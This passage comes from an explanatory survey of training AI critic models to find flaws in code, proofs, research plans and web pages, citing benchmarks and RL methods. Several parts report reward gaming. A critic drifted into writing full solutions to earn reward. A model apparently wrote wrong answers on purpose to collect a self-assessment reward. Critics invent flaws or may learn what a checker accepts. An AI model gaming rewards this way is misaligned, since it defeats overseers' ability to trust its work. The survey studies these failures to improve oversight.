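McAleese and colleagues considered the mismatch between planted and natural bugs a key weakness, and suggested training models to plant more realistic ones. Researchers have since used models to plant bugs, though often by prompting alone. For *Tricky²* (2026), GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model each inserted new bugs into programs that already contained human-made ones. Natural model errors would have been more realistic, but researchers cannot collect them at scale because they rarely know which code a model wrote and have limited access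 to private codebases.

Asking a strong model for a bug does not solve the problem. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 create bugs in real software projects in two ways. They either told it to break something on purpose, or asked it to add a feature and kept the result if the change accidentally broke an existing test. Most of the deliberate bugs involved faulty tracking of a program's state or confusion over whether two names refer to the same data, as in the `[[]] * n` example. The accidental bugs were more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that in human-written code. They involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate bugs, and Claude Sonnet 4 could repair only 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones.

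The difference also affected training. A model trained on accidental bugs did 2% better at fixing real software than one trained on deliberate bugs, even though it had about half as many examples. Sonwane and colleagues were training models to repair code rather than criticise it, but a critic trained on a narrow range of bugs faces the same risk, as CriticGPT's omissions showed.

Greater variety may still not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to notice and fix mistakes in their own working. They studied the errors that models made in four-digit multiplication and wrote a program to insert similar ones into correct solutions. For Gemma 3, the program could reproduce 99% of a sample of natural errors exactly. After training, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20%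 of natural ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context. The same wrong digit is easier to recognise when a program puts it in a random place than when it appears where the model itself tends to go wrong.

The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and learned by imitation to correct themselves, so the result may not apply to a large critic that learns from ratings. But it shows that a critic's score on planted errors can predict its performance on real errors poorly, even when the planted and real errors look alike.

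### Planting flaws in research plans

Contractors can no longer plant and judge every kind of error that developers care about. As AI systems take on more research, it matters whether they can recognise an experiment that would not support its conclusion. No test suite can check this, and raters need expert knowledge to judge it. Tampered ML, an October 2026 benchmark by Ebadian and colleagues, adapts the planted-bug method to this problem and uses models to do most of the planting.

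The researchers started with 981 prominent papers from three machine learning conferences. A model extracted the details of one experiment from each selected part of a paper and turned them into a research plan, typically about 1,050 words long. It then chose a methodological flaw and edited the plan to introduce it. Other model calls checked that the original plan matched the paper, that the edit would really change the experiment, that a reader could detect the flaw without the paper, and that no odd wording gave the flaw away.

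The most common flaw, at 20.5%, was a confounded comparison, in which something besides the method under test also changes. Other edits gave one method an unfair advantage, such as more tuning, or used a measure that did not match the claim. Leaks of test data into training, a familiar error in machine learning, made up only 2.8%.

Like the CriticGPT team, Ebadian and colleagues selected for difficulty. They removed pairs that a group of models had already solved, which left 1,858. People with graduate training in machine learning then reviewed a sample of 210 pairs. After adjusting for the sample's larger share of hard cases, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In most of the rejected cases, reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but did not think it made the experiment clearly worse. Acceptance was lowest, at 66%,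 for pairs where three strong models had all chosen the tampered plan, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable choices.

Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder plan in both orders, regardless of which plan came first, for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude Fable 5 did about as well but declined to answer some questions. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the one with the original plan first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

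When models chose the flawed plan, they had often identified the relevant detail but misjudged it. One flawed plan used image captions that leaked information to the method under test. A model identified the leak but counted it in the plan's favour, because that plan disclosed it while the original plan was less specific. Other models preferred a flawed procedure because it was standard in the field, or repeated the plan's justification for it. In one case, a model objected to excluding failed runs from a success rate when it read the original plan first, but praised the same choice when it read the original second.

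Better instructions corrected some of these errors. On 896 hard pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt told them that one plan in each pair contained a deliberate flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. This is encouraging for critics, which are meant to look for flaws, but in ordinary use a critic isn't told in advance that there is one.

The benchmark tests general-purpose models, and Ebadian and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, so it cannot show whether training on planted research flaws would help as it did with code. Real reviewers have no intact copy to compare with, so to get closer to those conditions, the researchers also had models score each plan separately from 0 to 100 and checked whether the original received the higher score. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse on this test than when it compared the plans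 directly. Claude Opus 5 was again the best, at 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

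## Can a critic learn from whether its advice works?

CriticGPT's training depended on contractors who planted bugs and then rated critiques. Reinforcement learning can also train a critic without anyone rating its critiques. A generator answers a question, the critic comments on the answer, the generator revises it, and an oracle, such as a set of unit tests, scores the revision. That score is the critic's reward, so critiques that lead to correct answers become more common with training.

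The method needs an oracle only during training. Afterwards, the critic can comment on work for which nobody has written tests.

### Training against a fixed generator

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to programming-contest problems and called their method CTRL. The generator and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training changed only the critic, so any rise in the score has to come from the critiques. Other researchers update the two models together.

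The critic reads a problem x and a first program y₀. It writes a critique c containing an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", under instructions not to write out the solution. The generator then reads the problem, its first program and the critique, and writes a revised program y₁. The reward R(y₁) is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 if it does not. Training maximises the expected reward:

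J(θ) = E[R(y₁)], where c ~ Q_θ(c | x, y₀) and y₁ ~ π(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

Here Q_θ is the critic with trainable parameters θ, π is the fixed generator, and J is the share of revisions that pass.

This reward is noisy, because the generator can botch a revision after a good critique or stumble on a fix after a useless one. Xie and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind CriticGPT, but its value function could not predict the reward of a critique reliably. They switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value function because it compares several critiques of the same program. The critic writes eight, the generator makes one revision from each, and critique i gets an "advantage":

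A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight revisions pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successful critiques get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes the two more likely and the six less likely. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

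Groups in which everything fails are a serious problem early in training, since an untrained critic rarely writes anything that leads to a fix. CTRL therefore starts with a stage in which the critic gets hints based on test results. If the program fails some tests, the hint contains the input, the expected output and the actual output. If it crashes, the hint contains the error and the code that caused it. If it fails every test, the hint is to recommend starting over, and if it passes, the hint is to give brief praise. The critic uses the hint to write its critique but must not mention the hint, and the researchers discarded critiques that did. They then trained the critic to imitate the remaining critiques without seeing the hints.

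### Repair and damage

A critique can lead the generator to fix a wrong answer or to spoil a correct one. Xie and colleagues describe this with a two-state model, in which every answer is either correct or wrong. Let k be the chance that a correct answer stays correct after a round of critique and revision, and r the chance that a wrong answer gets repaired. If a share p of answers is correct before the round, the share afterwards is:

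p′ = k·p + r·(1 − p)

Their simulated generator starts with 10% of its answers correct. A strong critic keeps 90% of correct answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 9% + 27% = 36% after one round and 51.6% after two. Gains shrink as fewer wrong answers remain, and accuracy tends towards r / (r + 1 − k), where r is the share of wrong answers repaired and k is the share of correct answers kept. At that level, each round spoils as many answers as it repairs. For the strong critic, the limit is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%. A weak critic that keeps 70% and repairs 15% reaches 7% + 13.5% = 20.5% after one round and tends towards 0.15 / 0.45 = 33%.

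The final accuracy does not depend on the starting accuracy. The weak critic doubles the accuracy of a generator that is right 10% of the time, but it would lower the accuracy of one that is right half the time to 42.5% in a single round. The more accurate the generator, the more important it is for a critic to leave correct answers unchanged.

### Results on programming problems

The main test was CodeContests, a set of hard competitive programming problems. Every figure below is a percentage of all problems, so each row adds up. For example, the row for one round with the trained critic is 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76.

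| Feedback to the generator | Correct at the end | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained self-critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after the first stage only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Fully trained critic, one round | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Fully trained critic, two rounds | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
| Fully trained critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
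| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

After the first stage of training, the critic prompted more repairs but also caused so much extra damage that accuracy was no better than with untrained self-critique. Reinforcement learning removed most of the damage. After one round, the fully trained critic did as well as an untrained critic that could see the test results.

In the two-state model's terms, the untrained critic repaired 2.5% of wrong programs and damaged 23% of correct ones. The trained critic repaired 5.1% and damaged 11%. It damaged correct answers about as often as the simulated strong critic did, but repaired wrong ones only a sixth as often.

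If those rates stayed constant, the trained critic would reach 22% after five rounds. It actually reached 16.24%, probably because the wrong programs aren't all equally fixable and the easy ones get repaired first.

The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator that it had not trained with. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of the problems alone, 20.61% after five rounds of criticising itself, and 25.45% after five rounds with the trained critic. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 77.83% alone. Five rounds with GPT-4o as critic lowered its score to 74.60%, as the model predicts for a good generator with a careless critic. The trained critic raised the score slightly, from 77.83% to 78.68%.

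On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems, however, GPT-4o did better after one round with the untrained Qwen critic (35.36%) than with the trained one (33.39%). The trained critic also prompted larger rewrites. When Qwen2.5-Coder was the generator, 16.61% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of the originals.

### Timid and aggressive critics

A critic has to judge whether an answer is correct as well as suggest a repair, but CTRL's reward depends only on the final result. This reward may do little to improve the critic's judgment. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a combined score for telling passing programs from failing ones rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during the first stage, when the critic learned from test results. Reinforcement learning then raised the score only to 69.1.

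*Critique-RL* investigates the problem directly. Its researchers trained a small critic, Qwen2.5-3B, on school mathematics problems with three different rewards. With R(y₀) for the correctness of the first answer and R(y₁) for that of the revision, they were:

- **Final correctness:** R(y₁)
- **Improvement:** R(y₁) − R(y₀)
- **Correction:** 1 if a wrong answer becomes correct, 0.2 if a correct answer stays correct, and 0 if the revision is wrong

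The rewards for final correctness and improvement made the critic more cautious. It mostly encouraged the generator to keep its answer, so the generator spoiled fewer correct answers but fixed only slightly more wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic push harder for changes, so the generator fixed more wrong answers but did not spoil meaningfully fewer correct ones. Under every reward, the critic became better at judging either correct or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

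Some arithmetic makes these results less surprising. Suppose the critic can tell only that an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If it approves, the generator keeps the answer. If it objects, the generator spoils a correct answer half the time and repairs a wrong one 30% of the time. The expected rewards are then:

| Reward | Approve | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | 0.60 | 0.42 |
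| Improvement | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Correction | 0.12 | 0.18 |

When a critic is unsure, it does best to approve under the final correctness and improvement rewards, and to object under the correction reward. The first two rank critiques the same way because they differ only by R(y₀), which is fixed before the critic writes. A more accurate verdict would raise all three rewards, but only indirectly, through a revision that may fail for other reasons.

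*Critique-RL* addresses this problem by rewarding the verdict itself. In the first stage, the critic receives 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the oracle's and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the revision. In the second stage, the reward is R(y₁) plus a weighted bonus for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for accurate verdicts and successful revisions.

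With a generator and critic of 7 billion parameters, the two-stage method raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 45.74% without a critic to 58.40%. A critic trained by CTRL's method raised it to 53.86%. The two critics differed more in how often their verdicts were correct, which was 85.2% for the two-stage critic and 71.4% for the CTRL one. Across the three benchmarks used in training, the two-stage critic added an average of 9.02 percentage points, compared with 5.13 for CTRL. The two-stage critic added an average of 5.70 points on two other benchmarks, and only 2.36 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

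For the smaller 3B critic, accuracy on MATH was 36.9% without a critic and 44.2% with a critic trained only by imitation. Adding both stages of reinforcement learning raised it to 48.6%, so well over half of the total gain came from imitation. Removing any one part of the reinforcement learning lowered accuracy modestly, to 47.6% without the first stage, 45.9% without the second, and 47.3% with both stages but without the second's verdict terms.

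Accurate verdicts help little if neither the critic nor the generator can correct the errors. When the 7B critic advised a 72B generator on a 500-problem sample of MATH, 89.2% of its verdicts were correct, but the generator's accuracy rose only from 79.14% to 80.34%.

### The same split on web pages

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds of reward on working web pages. In its system, WebLoop, a single Qwen3.5-9B model writes a page, criticises it and revises it. Training updates all three roles, whereas CTRL keeps the generator fixed. An automated browser clicks through each page to check whether it meets its requirements, but the critic sees only the requirements and the code.

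The reward for discrimination is the share of failed requirements that the critic marks as failed, plus the share of satisfied requirements that it marks as satisfied, minus 1. A critic that calls everything broken therefore earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The reward for helpfulness is the average score of three revisions minus the score of the original page. Meng and colleagues trained four versions of the system with different critic rewards, and a fifth that learned to revise without any critique. The table gives scores on two benchmarks for the first draft and the revision:

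| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Discrimination first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |
| No critic | 35.6 → 40.0 | 22.6 → 26.7 |

Starting with discrimination gave the best final pages on both benchmarks, which agrees with *Critique-RL*. Meng and colleagues conclude that a critic should learn to diagnose flaws reliably before it learns to be useful.

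The staged version also wrote much better first drafts, because the critic shares its parameters with the generator. Its revisions improved on those drafts by only 2.4 and 4.7 points, while the version rewarded for helpfulness alone improved on its drafts by 3.7 and 11.9. Better drafts leave less to fix, so this doesn't prove that the staged critic was worse. But the experiment is stronger evidence for the staged schedule's effect on the whole system than for any claim about the critiques. On WebRise, revising without a critique scored 40.0. The best critic beat that by only 1.5 points, and the helpfulness-only version scored below it.

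### Advising an agent partway through a task

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) dropped both the imitation stage and the verdict reward. Their method, Caddie, trains a critic to advise an agent, a model that works through a task in steps by searching or using other tools. During training, they paused the agent at a random step and had the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent continued from that same point with each one, and the advice received a reward of 1 if the agent went on to complete the task and 0 if it failed. As in CTRL, the algorithm compared the 16 results and updated only the critic.

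The main test used MuSiQue, whose questions require an agent to combine two to four facts. The agent and the critic both started as Qwen3-4B. The agent searched 20 supplied passages and could ask the critic for advice up to three times. It answered 21.56% of questions correctly alone, 23.25% with the untrained critic and 46.88% with the trained one. With Kimi K3, a far larger model, prompted to act as the critic, the agent answered only 29.13% correctly.

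The trained critic also helped three generators that it had never trained with:

| Generator | Alone | With the trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 51.00% |

Transfer was weaker when the agents had to search Wikipedia. A critic trained for that setting added 0.81 to 6.19 points for the same three models. It also helped with unfamiliar tasks, such as a simulated retail help desk, where Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 50.31% to 58.12%. In one case, the critic trained on supplied passages made results worse, lowering the same model's score from 48.83% to 44.53% on DeepDive, a set of difficult web-search questions.

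Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, had already achieved similar transfer by rewarding the advisor based only on the advised model's results. On a tax calculation task, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained advisor raised the stronger GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test set had only 25 cases.

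What Caddie's critic learns depends partly on the agent it trains with. Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the Qwen3-4B agent directly on MuSiQue, which raised its score from 21.56% to 49.69%, slightly above what it had reached with the critic's help. Adding the existing critic then raised the score by only 2 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent raised it to 63.56%. On DeepDive, the small agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from advice about what to search for. The larger Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and gained most when the critic told it to stop and reply.

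### When the critic does the task itself

Polezhaev and colleagues found a more basic problem when they tried their method on step-by-step mathematics. After a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the generator to copy.

The reward encourages the critic to write full solutions instead of hints. Suppose a good hint leads the generator to the right answer 60% of the time. If the critic writes a complete solution and the generator always copies it, the generator is right as often as the critic is. Once the critic can solve more than 60% of problems, writing solutions therefore earns more reward than giving hints. From then on, training rewards correct solutions and penalises wrong ones, which makes the critic a better solver. No hint can beat a correct solution that the generator reliably copies, because that solution already earns the maximum reward.

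Accuracy rises, but the critic becomes a second generator that delivers its answers as critiques. Such a critic is unlikely to help oversee a model that is better at the task than it is, and overseeing such models is the main reason for wanting critics.

Tasks that require searching are less vulnerable to this problem, since the critic cannot search and may not have the necessary facts. Polezhaev and colleagues note that tool use alone does not rule it out. They instructed the critic not to complete the task, but on one DeepDive question, where the answer was the title of a 2019 paper, it told the agent to give a specific title as the final answer. The agent had already found that title, so this was partly advice to stop searching, but the critic still chose the answer.

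One possible remedy is to penalise giving away the answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them more easily, and reduces the rewriter's reward when a rewrite makes the correct answer much more predictable to a judge model. A similar penalty could apply to critiques, but it could also penalise valid ones, because pointing out a real error often makes the right answer more predictable.

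Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, avoided the incentive by not using task results as the reward. They trained small critics for coding agents to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to give high-level guidance and no concrete actions. They then trained the 4B critic further on pairs of its own critiques, using a judge model's preference for the one that was correct and clear. The trained critics raised the success rates of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. However, the method needs a stronger model to supply and judge the critiques.

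### Does a higher score mean that the critic finds flaws?

Outcome-based training clearly produces useful advice. In CTRL and Caddie, trained critics helped more than untrained ones, so the gain does not come only from receiving a comment or making a second attempt. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from finding real flaws.

Some of the advice has nothing to do with flaws. Asawa and colleagues used their method to teach advisors the unstated preferences of particular users, such as how each one liked a review to be written. The advisor gave its advice before the generator had written anything, so it had no answer to criticise, but the reward still rose from 40–60% to at least 85%. Caddie's critic may have learned something similar about MuSiQue, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer almost word for word. Advice to give a short answer in the expected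 form could raise the score without correcting any fact. Polezhaev and colleagues did not measure how much such advice contributed.

Even when there is a flaw, the generator can repair it after a poor diagnosis. One of CTRL's published examples is a program meant to count the stretches of a binary string with at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the stretches that meet each condition separately and adds the two totals, so it counts any stretch that meets both conditions twice. The trained critic's feedback mentions a problem with overlap, but also includes the false claim that the program does not consider every stretch. It recommends checking every stretch one at a time and counting each that qualifies. Following this advice would give a correct, though slower, program, and the false part of the critique would earn the same reward as the true part.

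Meng and colleagues describe a critique that was entirely wrong but did no harm. The critic reported that message selection on a page was broken because the code never updated a hidden checkbox. Selection actually worked, through a different mechanism. The model updated the checkbox anyway and the page still passed, so a reward for final correctness would have given the critique full credit.

WebLoop's revision step may make precise explanations even less important. It instructs the model to delete the code for every feature the critic flagged and rewrite it from scratch. A critic could therefore prompt many repairs just by flagging the right features, without explaining anything.

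Adding a reward for the verdict helps with only part of this. In another WebLoop example, two critiques of a petition page gave identical verdicts on every requirement and earned the same discrimination score. Only one found the actual fault, that the code treated opening the petition as signing it. The other proposed a change to how a window closes, and signing still didn't work. The helpfulness reward would give these two critiques different scores, but it can also penalise a sound critique. On another page, the critic correctly recommended adding a missing piece of code, but one of the revisions left it out and failed the test.

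Another limit is that the reward covers only flaws that the tests detect. In the earlier example of the function that should open files only in "/safedir", suppose no test tries a neighbouring folder such as "/safedir_other". The faulty program then passes, and a critic that points out the flaw gets no more reward than one that approves the code. It may get less if the attempted repair breaks something that the tests do cover. This kind of training can therefore teach a critic not to report the errors that a person would most want to know about.

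Many tasks have no tests. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) replaces the oracle with preferences between revised answers, still without rating the critiques themselves. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares that kind of reward with one from a judge model that reads the original answer, the critique and the revision. The judge scores whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it and whether that aspect of the answer improved. This comes closer to rewarding a critic for finding flaws, but it again requires a judge that can recognise a good critique.

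## How can a critic be kept from inventing flaws?

A critic can reach the right verdict for a false reason, and rewarding correct verdicts doesn't discourage this. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem and a remedy that later projects have adopted. The researchers wanted a model to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, where no test suite can determine whether the reasoning is valid.

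Their critic, which the paper calls a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives the proof a mark:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

Mathematicians marked a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. The critic's first reward was R_format × R_score, where R_format is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and

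R_score = 1 − |critic's mark − expert's mark|

Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips an easy case. A critic that gives it 0.5 earns the full reward of 1, whether it points out the missing case or a division by zero that never happens. With only three possible marks, it isn't hard to give the right one by luck, and training then reinforces the invented flaw.

### A second model that checks the critique

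The remedy is meta-verification, which means checking whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify its mark. Mathematicians rated a set of critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give similar ratings. A critique gets 0 if all its reported flaws are false and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, or if it reports none, it gets 1, reduced to 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its mark doesn't fit the flaws listed. This rating then multiplies the earlier reward:

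R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

For the proof that deserves 0.5, the rewards are now:

| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.5 and names the missing case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0.5, names the missing case and an invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives 0.5 for an invented flaw only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 1 and reports no flaws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from an explicit instruction that the meta-verifier must accept a critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The meta-verifier therefore protects only precision, and a missed flaw lowers the critic's reward only if it leads the critic to give the proof the wrong mark. A critic that names one fatal error in a proof with three can still earn the full reward. Limiting the check to reported flaws makes meta-verification much easier, since the meta-verifier only has to check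 a short list of claims and never has to search the proof.

With the new reward, the average rating of the critic's work on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks remained just as accurate. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings were also part of the reward. The average could have risen because the critic learned what the meta-verifier accepts, or because it listed fewer flaws. Shao and colleagues report no expert ratings of the same critiques.

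### How often are the reasons wrong?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and a model rated other models' critiques by comparing them with the experts' notes. Its ratings agreed with human ratings 96.7% of the time, though having the notes made its task far easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which works without them.

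Across 11 models, the share of invalid proofs that a model rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when rejections counted only if their reasons were sound. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the share fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own critic with each kind of reward. The critic rewarded only for its verdicts caught 67.3% of invalid proofs, while the critic also rewarded for its reasons caught 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. Checking the reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, but the test contained only 94 proofs, so the difference is four or five proofs at most.

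When strong models reject valid proofs, they usually exaggerate a flaw rather than invent one. GPT-5.5 was too strict in 94 of its 95 wrongful rejections, for example by treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error. Checking only whether a flaw exists might miss this, so it matters that DeepSeek's meta-verifier also checks whether the score fits the flaws.

Some apparent false alarms point to real errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reviewed proofs that human graders had passed but a model had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the graders had missed, nine concerned minor errors and two were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense.

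One method checks each proof several times and rejects it if any check finds a flaw. With GPT-5-mini on olympiad proofs, a version that also examined smaller and smaller parts of each proof raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%. Majority voting barely helped, because a subtle flaw that only one check finds is outvoted.

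Invented flaws are especially harmful under a rule like this. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, eight independent checks will together reject about 34% of them (1 − 0.95⁸).

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues noticed that their generator was a poor critic of its own work. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to follow each proof with a self-critique, and rewarded both parts:

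R = R_format × (0.76 × proof's mark + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

The separate critic supplies the proof's mark. R_score compares this with the mark the generator gave itself, and R_meta rates the self-critique.

| Proof's mark | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Partly correct, with real flaws named | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Correct | 0.50 |
| 0 | Failed, with real flaws named | 0.24 |
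| 0 | Failed, with only invented flaws named | 0 |
| 0 | Correct | 0 |

A generator that cannot solve a problem gets a higher reward if it reports that its proof is flawed, but only if it can explain what is wrong. A correct solution still gets a far higher reward, so the generator has no incentive to write a bad proof on purpose and then report its flaws.

The weighting matters because models can exploit a reward for criticism. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correctly judging its own fresh answers, but not for the answers themselves. The model appeared to start writing wrong answers on purpose and labelling everything wrong, so it earned the reward every time.

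DeepSeek's formula also discourages hunches, which is a less obvious drawback. Suppose the generator estimates that its proof has a 40% chance of being correct and a 60% chance of deserving 0, and that if the proof is wrong, the generator can name a real flaw only half the time. Calling the proof correct scores an average of 0.40 on the self-assessment part, before weighting, while calling it failed scores 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. The generator therefore does better to call the proof correct even though it is probably wrong. Multiplying by R_meta suppresses invented flaws, but it can also suppress justified suspicions that the model cannot put into words. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that models have many such suspicions.

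### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the critic needs new marked proofs to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the marking:

1. The critic writes many independent critiques of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports flaws several times, and the critique counts as valid if most assessments confirm it.
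3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest mark are valid, the proof gets that mark.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose 13 of 16 critiques find no flaws in a proof and the other three give it 0 because of a missing case. If the meta-verifier confirms two of those three and the rule requires two confirmations, the proof gets 0, whereas majority voting would have passed it.

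Repeated critiques make up for a weak critic only if the critic sometimes notices the flaw. If each critique has an independent 10% chance of catching it, 16 critiques will all miss it 19% of the time, and 64 will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the critic never notices that kind of flaw, the proof gets a score of 1 however many critiques are run, and the next round of training teaches the critic to approve it. In the last two rounds, this labelling process replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but give no figures.

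For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of 64 or more proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 critiques. The search depends on a low rate of false alarms, because if just one critique in 100 contained an invented flaw, a correct proof would fail this test almost half the time.

In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that the model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these scores do not depend on the critic's verdict. They show that the whole system worked, but not how much meta-verification contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not run the system without it.

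Several major AI proofs of 2026 came with versions for formal proof checkers such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. When a problem has a formal statement, nobody has to trust a critic's verdict. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and translation can take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues cite a system that needed hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens on average to solve one Putnam problem formally. Most work that people want critics for, such as essays and research plans, has no formal statement.

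### Other ways to check the reasons

A critic can be correct half the time by guessing whether an answer is right or wrong, so Yang and colleagues also reward successful revisions, as *Critique-RL* does. Their critic earns 0.7 for a correct verdict. If it called the answer wrong, it can earn up to 0.7 more, depending on how many of several revisions based on its critique are correct.

Suppose two critiques correctly reject an answer. One identifies the real error and three of four revisions succeed, so it earns 0.7 + 0.525 = 1.225. The other invents an error and only one of four revisions succeeds, so it still earns 0.7 + 0.175 = 0.875. More revisions would reduce the role of luck but would not fully separate the two critiques. The researchers used only one revision per critique to save computation, and this still improved both answers and verdicts on a set of competition problems.

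EnGRICH, the October 2026 method of Li and colleagues, scores a critique against its checklist of points learned from human critiques. If the critique covers m points, omits u and misstates e, its quality is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three of five checklist points and omits the other two scores 6/8 = 0.75. If it misstates those two instead, it scores 6/10 = 0.60, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. However, an invented flaw unrelated to any checklist point does not lower the score.

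The checklist reward still made critiques more reliable. Li and colleagues measured how often a model chose the better of two answers but gave a critique that disagreed with the main argument of a human critique. With the reward, this happened in 17.1% of Gemma3-12B's correct choices, compared with 25.8% without it.

They also used their trained models as reward models for a small generator, which McAleese and colleagues had not tested with CriticGPT. The generator's score on an instruction-following test rose from 84.8% to 87.1%, but it fell to 83.7% with a reward model trained only on correct choices. EnGRICH also chooses the better answer more often, so the improvement may not come from the critiques.

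Images allow a simpler check. In *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the critic draws a box around the part of a picture that does not match the request. A fixed rule compares the box with a reference box, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Critics trained this way judged images as well as critics whose written explanations were graded by a second model. The rule took about a thousandth of the time, and there was no second model for the critic to fool. But a box shows only where a flaw is, so a critic could mark the right place while misunderstanding the problem.

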